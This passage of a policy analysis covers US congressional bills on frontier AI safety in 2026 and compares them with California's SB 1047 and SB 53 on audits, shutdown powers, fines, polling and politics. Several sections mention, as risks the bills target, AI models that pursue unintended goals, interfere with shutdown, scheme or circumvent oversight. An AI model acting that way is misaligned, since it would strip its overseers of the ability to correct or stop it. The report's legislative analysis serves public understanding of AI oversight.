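Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson are the most powerful opponents. Johnson has called for self-regulation, and Solender noted that he also told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation." Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, chairs the House Science Committee, one of the two committees that received the FRONTIER Act. In July, Babin (2026) argued in *Trump sees the China threat* that winning the race with China depends on smart policy, "not government control."

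Some conservatives fear government control of AI more than they fear the models themselves. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, Charles (2026) warned that the Lieu–Moran kill-switch bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim." Charles overstates this power, because the government could act only after certain kinds of incident. However, the bill's loose wording about unintended goals gives the complaint some basis.

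Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, objected to the kill switch because, he said, models cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist a shutdown. He preferred mandatory monitoring, which is also regulation, so he disagreed about the remedy rather than the need for regulation. His objection is a weak reason to wait, because a company can build a shutdown system more easily before it needs one.

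The industry is divided, and so are some companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants strong regulation in democracies. To slow China down, he also wants tighter limits on chip exports and on copying models through distillation. These limits might reduce the danger, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. After Amodei published a plan for safer development, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access is a great idea," and promised to do it. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political network that supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the network $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

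Advocates who reject preemption oppose some of the same bills because they want more regulation. The groups behind the September 16 letter did not want Congress to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Sponsors could win over many of these advocates by making federal law a minimum that states can exceed, as Trahan has now proposed, but they would risk losing Republicans who share the view of Leading the Future's donors.

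### What voters say they want

*Trump and AI* (2026) reports results by party from an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. Respondents chose safety, innovation or "not sure" in answer to "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" They also said whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI policy.

| Percent of likely voters | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
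|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 76 | 80 | 73 | 77 |
| Innovation first | 12 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Not sure which | 11 | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| Approve of Trump on AI | 19 | 4 | 40 | 15 |
| Disapprove of Trump on AI | 52 | 86 | 18 | 50 |
| Not sure about Trump on AI | 29 | 10 | 42 | 36 |

The margin of error is 4 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the seven-point difference between Democrats and Republicans on safety might be partly due to chance. The question also implies that safety has no drawbacks, and some of these voters might answer differently if they had to choose between a safer model and one released a year earlier.

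Other polls from the same weeks had similar results, though their questions were worded differently. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73 percent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. If about 30 percent of the sample were Republicans, most Republicans must have supported the standards, because the other 14 percent of the sample could not include half of them. We can't conclude that most Republicans were concerned about human survival, because the other 27 percent could include most of them. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

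In early October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, and the same share gave priority to protecting American workers. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 22, nearly two-thirds of voters wanted "government regulation" of AI, well below the 91 percent who told Quinnipiac they wanted safety guardrails. Different samples may explain part of the gap, but "regulation" also appeals less than "guardrails," especially to conservatives.

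None of these results measures support for a particular bill. Someone who wants independent standards might favor the Hawley–Blumenthal tests, the FRONTIER Act's hired assessors or a full licensing system. A voter who wants strong rules could reasonably take either side on preemption, the AI question that most divides Congress. The polls are good evidence that a member of either party can support some kind of AI safety law without offending most voters, but much weaker evidence that voters would punish a member who let every bill die in committee.

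### Campaign money and the midterms

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence that calculation. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, followed months later and supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic donated to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, while Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Stan reported that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

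Both networks were spending to keep AI from becoming a one-party issue. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and its ads vary with the audience. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that one ad funded by an AI super PAC praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA," while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Public First's sister organization also announced a $15 million project in July to build support for safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

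The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, the best-known author of a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second. The industry's money may have helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks were more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have favored safe candidates because donating to one almost guarantees a grateful member of Congress. But Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center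 Darline."

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But Democrats won a historic victory that night, even in states that rarely elect them, and most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Their defeats may therefore have had little to do with AI. Voters also backed limits on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes show anger about the industry, but voters who want lower electricity bills do not necessarily want tests for bioweapons risk.

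Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them at least partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Trahan cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor, but she has an interest in that reading, and a factor can matter to voters without changing their votes. Hashim's view fits the size of the victory better, since the economy and an unpopular president can explain most of it.

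The day after the election, Democrats seemed on course to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Hashim expects them to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027. But Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majorities. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill after such a defeat, which is possible but hard to predict.

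Democrats may not stay united either. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) points out that the party's new members agree on little about AI. Some, like Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, want to pause development, while others would settle for incident reports and audits.

### The House AI safety caucus

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, announced the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19 with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill-switch bill, and Don Beyer of Virginia. The caucus, a voluntary group of members who share an interest, plans to brief members quickly after AI incidents, endorse bipartisan bills and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute.

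Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted 26 founding members of the caucus, seven of them Republicans, not including the three co-chairs. The full list in Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) has 29 names, including eight Republicans, three of whom are from Utah. The members include Obernolte and Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence. Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, who had asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, also joined.

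Moran said AI "should not be a partisan issue." His Republican colleagues joined the caucus despite Trump's opposition to new rules, so membership carried some political risk. But they make up less than 4 percent of House Republicans, and joining does not commit anyone to vote for a bill. Whitesides told Politico that he wanted the caucus to be a "conduit" for bringing legislation to the House floor (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). The caucus cannot hold a markup or schedule a vote, so it will have to persuade the committee chairs and the Speaker.

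### Why support crosses party lines

Public opinion partly explains why members of both parties work together on these bills. Voters in both parties want AI to be safe, which helps explain why sponsoring a bill is fairly low-risk for a Republican. But if public opinion were the main reason, the bills would have far more sponsors. *Trump and AI* reports that nearly three-quarters of Republican voters put safety first, yet the FRONTIER Act began with three Republican sponsors in the House. Blumenthal and Hawley also started work in 2023, well before AI was a major election issue.

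It may matter more that the parties have not taken fixed positions on AI. In the same poll, 42 percent of Republicans were unsure about Trump's AI policy, but almost none were unsure about his performance as president. Many had evidently not yet adopted his position on AI. Democrats were split too, as their fight over SB 1047 showed.

This openness may not last. The political scientist Frances Lee found in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that senators divided more along party lines when a president made an issue a priority, even if the issue had little to do with ideology. Trump has now taken a clear position, and polls by Quinnipiac University (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026) and Rasmussen gave Democrats an advantage on AI. An issue that helps one party win elections gives the other a reason to oppose that party's bills or, as Spicer suggested, to offer its own version.

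People with different motives can also support the same rule. Someone who fears Chinese hackers, someone who distrusts Silicon Valley and someone who expects AI to escape human control can all support testing powerful models and reporting incidents. This explains the content of the bills better than the other theories do, because most of the bills would require companies to disclose, test or report something, which is useful whichever fear turns out to be right. Agreement gets harder when a bill must specify what happens after a model fails a test. Someone worried about China may want the model fixed and released quickly, while Casar would stop development.

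Solender suggests that crises bring the parties together. He points to 2021 and 2022, when Congress passed major bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Those laws also had a president willing to sign them. The summer's hacking incidents had some effect, since the November caucus cited them as a reason for its creation. IAPP, relying on Semafor's sources, attributed the Senate bill largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher. But Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and Romney's bill was even older, so the incidents made existing efforts more urgent but did not start most of them.

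All four explanations are about why members agree, but agreement has not been enough to get a vote. In September the Senate blocked a short bill by John Kennedy, a Republican, that would have required a shutdown mechanism, even though his party controlled the chamber. In *Is Bipartisanship Dead?* (2015), the political scientist Laurel Harbridge found that House members kept cosponsoring bills across party lines while recorded votes became much more partisan, largely because leaders chose to bring up more divisive bills. The frontier AI bills fit her account well. Johnson did not schedule a vote on any of them in 2026, so nobody knows how many members would have voted yes. Votes under new leaders in January could show more support than the lists of sponsors suggest, or they could show that some members supported a bill only while it had no chance of passing.

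### A comparison with chip export controls

Congress has gone further on limiting China's access to advanced AI chips. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had promoted the measure. It would have made chipmakers offer their best products to American customers before selling them to China. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so that a Chinese company could not simply rent controlled chips through a cloud service. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales.

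Members with different motives find it easier to agree on chip export controls. National security conservatives want to slow China's military, critics of large technology companies are happy to restrain Nvidia, and some safety advocates want to preserve an American lead that would leave time for caution. A chip bill also builds on an existing system of export licenses, so Congress does not have to create a regulator or define a dangerous model. It largely avoids the dispute over preemption because the federal government already controls exports. Speaker Johnson's warning about losing to China is a strong argument against slowing American models, but it supports these controls. Nvidia replies that the controls push Chinese customers toward Chinese chips.

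Nvidia and the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, and congressional negotiators left it out of the final defense bill in December 2025. The negotiators also left out the proposed ban on state AI laws.

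## What the federal bills share with SB 1047 and where they differ

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but federal proposals have since included several of its main provisions. The FRONTIER Act provides for outside audits, the Lieu–Moran bill includes a shutdown requirement, and the Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care. The bills' wording shows copying in some places. Elsewhere the provisions are only similar, and could also have come from a common source or from people solving the same problem separately.

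### The definitions side by side

SB 1047 defined "critical harm," while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define "catastrophic risk." The table compares the final text of SB 1047, SB 53 as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | FRONTIER Act (introduced 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
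| Later fine-tuning | Creates a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Counts toward the total | Counts toward the total |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties," with no number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Property damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Help with weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | The same four, if the help is expert-level | The same four plus cyber weapons, if the help is not publicly available |
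| Theft of weights | Reportable if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Loss of control | Reportable if the model acts without a user's request and this demonstrably increases the risk | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Failure of safety controls | Reportable if critical and it demonstrably increases the risk | Not listed | Not listed |
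| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The FRONTIER Act's drafters worked from SB 53 or a close copy of it. Both texts define a frontier AI framework in the same words, describe catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" arising from a single incident, and list the same three exclusions in the same order. New York copied most of these definitions when it rewrote the RAISE Act, so the drafters may have worked from either state's law, though the 72-hour deadline and the registration rule suggest New York's.

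A drafting error is another sign that someone adapted an older text. The U.S. House version of the FRONTIER Act numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter. It defines a frontier developer by the "technical specifications" in "subsection (l)," but the intended definition is number 12, and "l" is the twelfth letter. SB 53 letters its definitions and uses the phrase "technical specifications" at the same point. An earlier federal draft could also have used letters, so the error supports the other evidence but would prove little alone.

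Some of the shared language is older than SB 53. SB 1047 defined its safety and security protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols," a phrase that appears in both later definitions of a framework. SB 53 also used the name "safety and security protocol" at first, until amendments changed it to "frontier AI framework," according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

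### What the House drafters changed

According to the same analysis, California legislators narrowed some reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm." The House drafters kept SB 53's four kinds of incident, in the same order, but removed the injury condition from theft of weights and loss of control. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also omits that condition, so the change was probably deliberate. This change reverses one of the concessions that made SB 53 weaker than SB 1047.

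The FRONTIER Act also moves back toward SB 1047 by adding cyber weapons. Like SB 1047, it would cover some help that a model gives a human attacker, such as writing malware, if the help was not publicly available and the damage could be large enough. SB 53 seems to leave such attacks out.

However, the House drafters kept SB 53's narrower rule on repeated attacks. Suppose criminals use a model to attack 20 water utilities over a year and do $60 million of damage each time, for a total of $1.2 billion. SB 1047 counted a series of cyberattacks together, so the total would be more than twice its minimum. Under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, the developer could argue that these were 20 separate incidents, each far below the $1 billion minimum.

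The drafters also dropped one of the ten topics that SB 53 requires frameworks to cover: the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk of the model "circumventing oversight mechanisms." That topic was the one most closely related to the attack on Hugging Face. Large developers would still have to send the Commerce Department regular summaries of their internal-use risks.

Federal law could also eventually influence California's. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with federal ones where that suits the state law's purposes. If Congress enacted a broader definition of a frontier model, the department might have to recommend it to the state legislature.

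### Why 10^26 proves little

The compute threshold is the most visible feature the bills share, but it is the weakest evidence that the federal bills borrowed from SB 1047. An early version of SB 1047 contained the threshold, according to an analysis from the California State Senate. But President Biden's executive order had used the same figure in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill. The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" also comes from that order. Romney's group openly took its threshold from the order, and Hawley and Blumenthal could have done the same.

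Besides the threshold, SB 1047 took from Biden's executive order the two figures it used to define a large computing cluster, a capacity of 10^20 operations a second and a network speed of 100 gigabits a second. Romney's bill used the 10^20 figure for data centers. It also took the figure from the order, not from SB 1047.

Apart from the threshold, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill shares almost no wording with SB 1047. It uses its own terms, such as "adverse AI incident" and "scheming behavior," and it does not require a safety protocol or an annual audit. Both bills address loss of control, but many AI researchers worried about it long before either bill.

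### Audits, shutdown and reasonable care

The audit requirement is the best example of an SB 1047 provision returning in a federal bill. It was a late addition to SB 1047, since a California State Assembly analysis lists it among proposed committee amendments, with audits starting in 2028. The final text moved the start date to 2026. The House drafters could not have taken the requirement from SB 53, which does not require audits.

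Parts of the FRONTIER Act's audit section match SB 1047 nearly word for word. Both require a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel," and the auditor's recommendations for improving its "policies and processes for ensuring compliance." Both also require the company to keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. SB 1047 mistakenly had the lead auditor certify "the results of the auditor," which the House drafters corrected to "the results of the audit."

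So many matches are very unlikely to be accidental, but the House drafters may not have worked directly from SB 1047. They may have taken the language from Illinois's SB 315, a law that also requires an independent audit.

The copied passages have a narrower effect in the federal bill. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with all of a developer's main duties, including reasonable care, while the FRONTIER Act's auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework called for one day of testing before release, a company that tested for a day would pass, unless the Commerce Department's minimum requirements were stricter. SB 1047's auditor would have had to consider whether one day was reasonable. SB 1047 also allowed fines against auditors who recklessly broke its rules, but the FRONTIER Act's fines for audit violations apply only to developers.

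The independent verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act come closer to judging whether safeguards are adequate, but they derive from a different California bill, SB 813, which proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. According to a California State Senate analysis, an applicant's plan had to ensure "acceptable mitigation of risk." The FRONTIER Act closely resembles this in that it would license verifiers whose plans ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." However, its test compares a model's benefits with its risks, while SB 813's test was whether developers would exercise "heightened care."

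The shutdown provisions are weaker evidence that Congress drew on SB 1047. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down and to describe when they would, but it gave no official a specific power to order a shutdown. The Lieu–Moran bill would require the same ability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Both bills cover models that took more than $100 million of computing power, and both mention disruption to critical infrastructure. But New York also used a $100 million figure in the RAISE Act as first signed, and anyone planning to switch off a widely used model would think of the effect on hospitals and power grids.

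The Lieu–Moran bill's triggers for a shutdown order look more like those in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Both bills use the term "loss-of-control scenario" and cover a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend or interferes with a shutdown. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) quotes the term from the Lieu–Moran text. The Lieu–Moran bill may therefore draw as much on a Republican senator's bill as on Wiener's.

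The Senate negotiators published no text, so nobody can compare their wording on reasonable care with SB 1047's. They may have known about SB 1047, but the idea of a duty of care is far older than either proposal, and they could have thought of it without the bill. SB 53 retains a trace of the idea in its findings, which state that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care." Legislative findings do not create a duty, so a prosecutor could not sue a company for ignoring that statement.

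The main federal bills omit other parts of SB 1047. Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the FRONTIER Act protects whistleblowers, ties fines to the cost of training, or requires cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model. Romney's bill included checks on foreign cloud customers, but his group had proposed customer checks in April 2024, while SB 1047 was still in the legislature.

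### The federal bills compared

The next table covers the main bipartisan proposals. The Senate column relies on what aides and lobbyists told reporters in September 2026, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

| | Romney bill (2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Lieu–Moran bill (July 2026) | Senate draft (September 2026) | SAFE AI Act (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
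| Agency | Commerce | Energy | Commerce | Homeland Security | Commerce | Commerce |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or meant for listed risky fields | Models above 10^26 operations | Models above 10^26 operations, with three tiers of developer | Models with more than $100 million of computing and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | The most advanced models | Frontier developers |
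| Condition of release | File evaluation results; no release if Commerce prohibits it | Take part in testing and supply requested materials | Publish a report; large developers must also register | Be able to restrict the model and shut it down | Commerce could block a model | Pass federal tests and meet federal standards |
| Auditor or tester | The developer, using a government test | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Hired auditor for large developers, plus an IVO for very large ones | None | Government auditors, if Commerce sends them | Government evaluators inside companies |
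| Emergency power | None separate from the power to prohibit release | None | Orders of up to 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | Restriction or shutdown after an incident, with no end date | No separate power reported | Commerce could stop a seriously dangerous model |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day; prison for deploying a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Not public | Civil penalties |
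| State law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No new state duties in three areas | Mostly left in place | Barred for certain risks | Federal floor |

The proposals differ most in who decides whether a model can be released. SB 1047 would have let the developer decide whether a model was safe enough, and the state could have challenged that decision in court. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also leaves the decision to the developer, as does the FRONTIER Act outside an emergency. The Romney bill, the Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act would let a federal official overrule the developer on safety grounds. Republicans helped write all three, so some Republicans have supported more direct government control than SB 1047 proposed.

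SB 1047 was still stricter than most federal proposals in that it would have made releasing an unreasonably dangerous model illegal even if no official had noticed the danger. Under Romney's bill, a developer that filed its results honestly could release the same model unless the government stopped it. The California approach works better when officials lack the staff to examine every model, but companies get a clearer answer before release under the federal one.

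Congress could combine many of these provisions. The Energy Department could test models for weapons risks while hired auditors checked frameworks and Homeland Security handled shutdowns. Emergency powers would be harder to combine because the FRONTIER Act reserves emergency orders for the Commerce Secretary. The provisions on state law conflict directly, since a federal rule cannot both allow and bar stricter state laws on the same subject.

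### One developer under four texts

Suppose a company in California has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months it has had $2 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on AI. Assume also that:

- $900 million of the revenue came in the last calendar year
- the computing for the training run cost $300 million at cloud prices
- the company keeps the model's weights private
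- each text applies alone, with all its regulations in place and its starting dates past.

All four texts cover this company. Its model is above both of SB 1047's thresholds, and its $900 million in revenue makes it a large developer under SB 53. Coverage under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill depends only on computation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company is large because it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, so it needs a yearly compliance audit. It would need an IVO only if it were very large, which takes both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

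The period over which a law measures revenue can also matter. If the company had earned $900 million, $650 million and then $450 million in successive years, its total would still be $2 billion, and it would remain a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. It would no longer be one under SB 53, which considers only the last calendar year, so California would stop requiring it to publish a framework even though its model would be just as capable.

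Suppose the company's tests show that the model can give a chemist useful, unpublished advice on making a nerve agent. A filter blocks the advice in 95 of 100 attempts.

Under SB 1047, the company would have to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. If it was, releasing the model would be illegal, and the attorney general could challenge the company's judgment in court. Under SB 53, whether the company can release the model depends mainly on its own framework. If the framework accepts a filter that works 95 percent of the time, the company can release the model and publish a summary of the results, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

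Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand the model's weights and make its own attempt to defeat the filter. The company could still release the model after a damning report, as long as it had cooperated. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to follow a framework that met the Commerce Department's minimum requirements, so those requirements might determine whether it could release the model. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, an emergency order could stop the release.

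If someone stole a released model's weights but nobody had been hurt yet, the FRONTIER Act would give the company 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. SB 1047 would have given it the same time to tell the state attorney general, because a thief could remove the model's filter, increasing the risk of an attack. SB 53 requires no report until the theft causes death or injury, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not require incident reports.

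### Thirty days of a violation

A company that refused for 30 days to give the Energy Department requested materials would face a fine of at least $30 million under the U.S. Senate text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, $30 million would be the maximum fine for going 30 days without publishing a framework, and a court could impose much less.

Defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, or $300 million over 30 days. That is ten times the Hawley–Blumenthal minimum of $30 million, but the larger fine is for continuing to run a model that the government considers an imminent danger, while the smaller one is for withholding information from testers. The $300 million would be a third of this company's yearly revenue, compared with about 3 percent for the $30 million. The FRONTIER Act's fine for operating without a current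 registration is much lower, at $10,000 a day, or $300,000 over 30 days.

A court could review a 45-day provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If a company defied the order for 30 days and the Secretary then let it lapse, the company might owe up to $300 million in fines, even though the government never had to justify the order to a judge. Congress could fix this by letting the company contest the order when the government sues to collect the fine.

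The California fines do not grow each day in the same way. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which would be the maximum here if a court treated the 30 days as one violation. Based on the $300 million computing cost, SB 1047's maximum would have been $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. A company that only published its protocol a month late would probably have owed nothing under SB 1047.

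The Lieu–Moran bill has the highest fine. If the model brought in at least $500 million of this company's revenue last year, defying a shutdown order for 30 days could cost the company $600 million at the daily maximum reported in Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

### Divisions between and within the parties

The parties come closest to dividing over state AI laws. Republican leaders have repeatedly tried to replace these laws with a national standard. Cantwell led Democrats in opposing those attempts, and Trahan now wants a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. But the FRONTIER Act's three Democratic sponsors, including Trahan, originally accepted limits on the states. Among Republicans, Maloy prefers a floor, and Blackburn helped defeat the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

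This disagreement can determine how members vote on provisions that are not themselves partisan. Only two Republicans in the California Assembly voted for SB 1047, which included the audit. Three House Republicans sponsored nearly the same audit language in the FRONTIER Act, which combined it with a single national rulebook. They may have accepted the audit partly because of what else was in the bill, although SB 1047's duty of care gave Republicans another reason to reject the California bill.

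Republicans disagree about liability. Hawley wants people harmed by AI to be able to sue its developers, and Blackburn has proposed a federal duty of care, while Speaker Johnson would leave companies to regulate themselves. Democrats were divided over the duty of care in 2024, when eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. They now disagree more about whether to stop some AI development altogether, as Casar wants.

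Members of Congress don't divide clearly by party over which agency to use. Hawley, a Republican, and the Democrats Blumenthal and Cantwell all want the Energy Department or its laboratories to test models. Cruz and Obernolte, both Republicans, have worked with Democrats on proposals that rely on the Commerce Department. Members' views seem to depend more on whether they trust nuclear weapons scientists or an agency used to dealing with business.

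The parties differed more clearly in 2026 over whether to hold votes. Many Democrats wanted them, but Republican leaders did not schedule any. Lieu, now chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wants Congress to pass his shutdown bill in the lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). His new position should help the bill once Democrats control the House in January, but some Republicans may start to see it as a Democratic bill.
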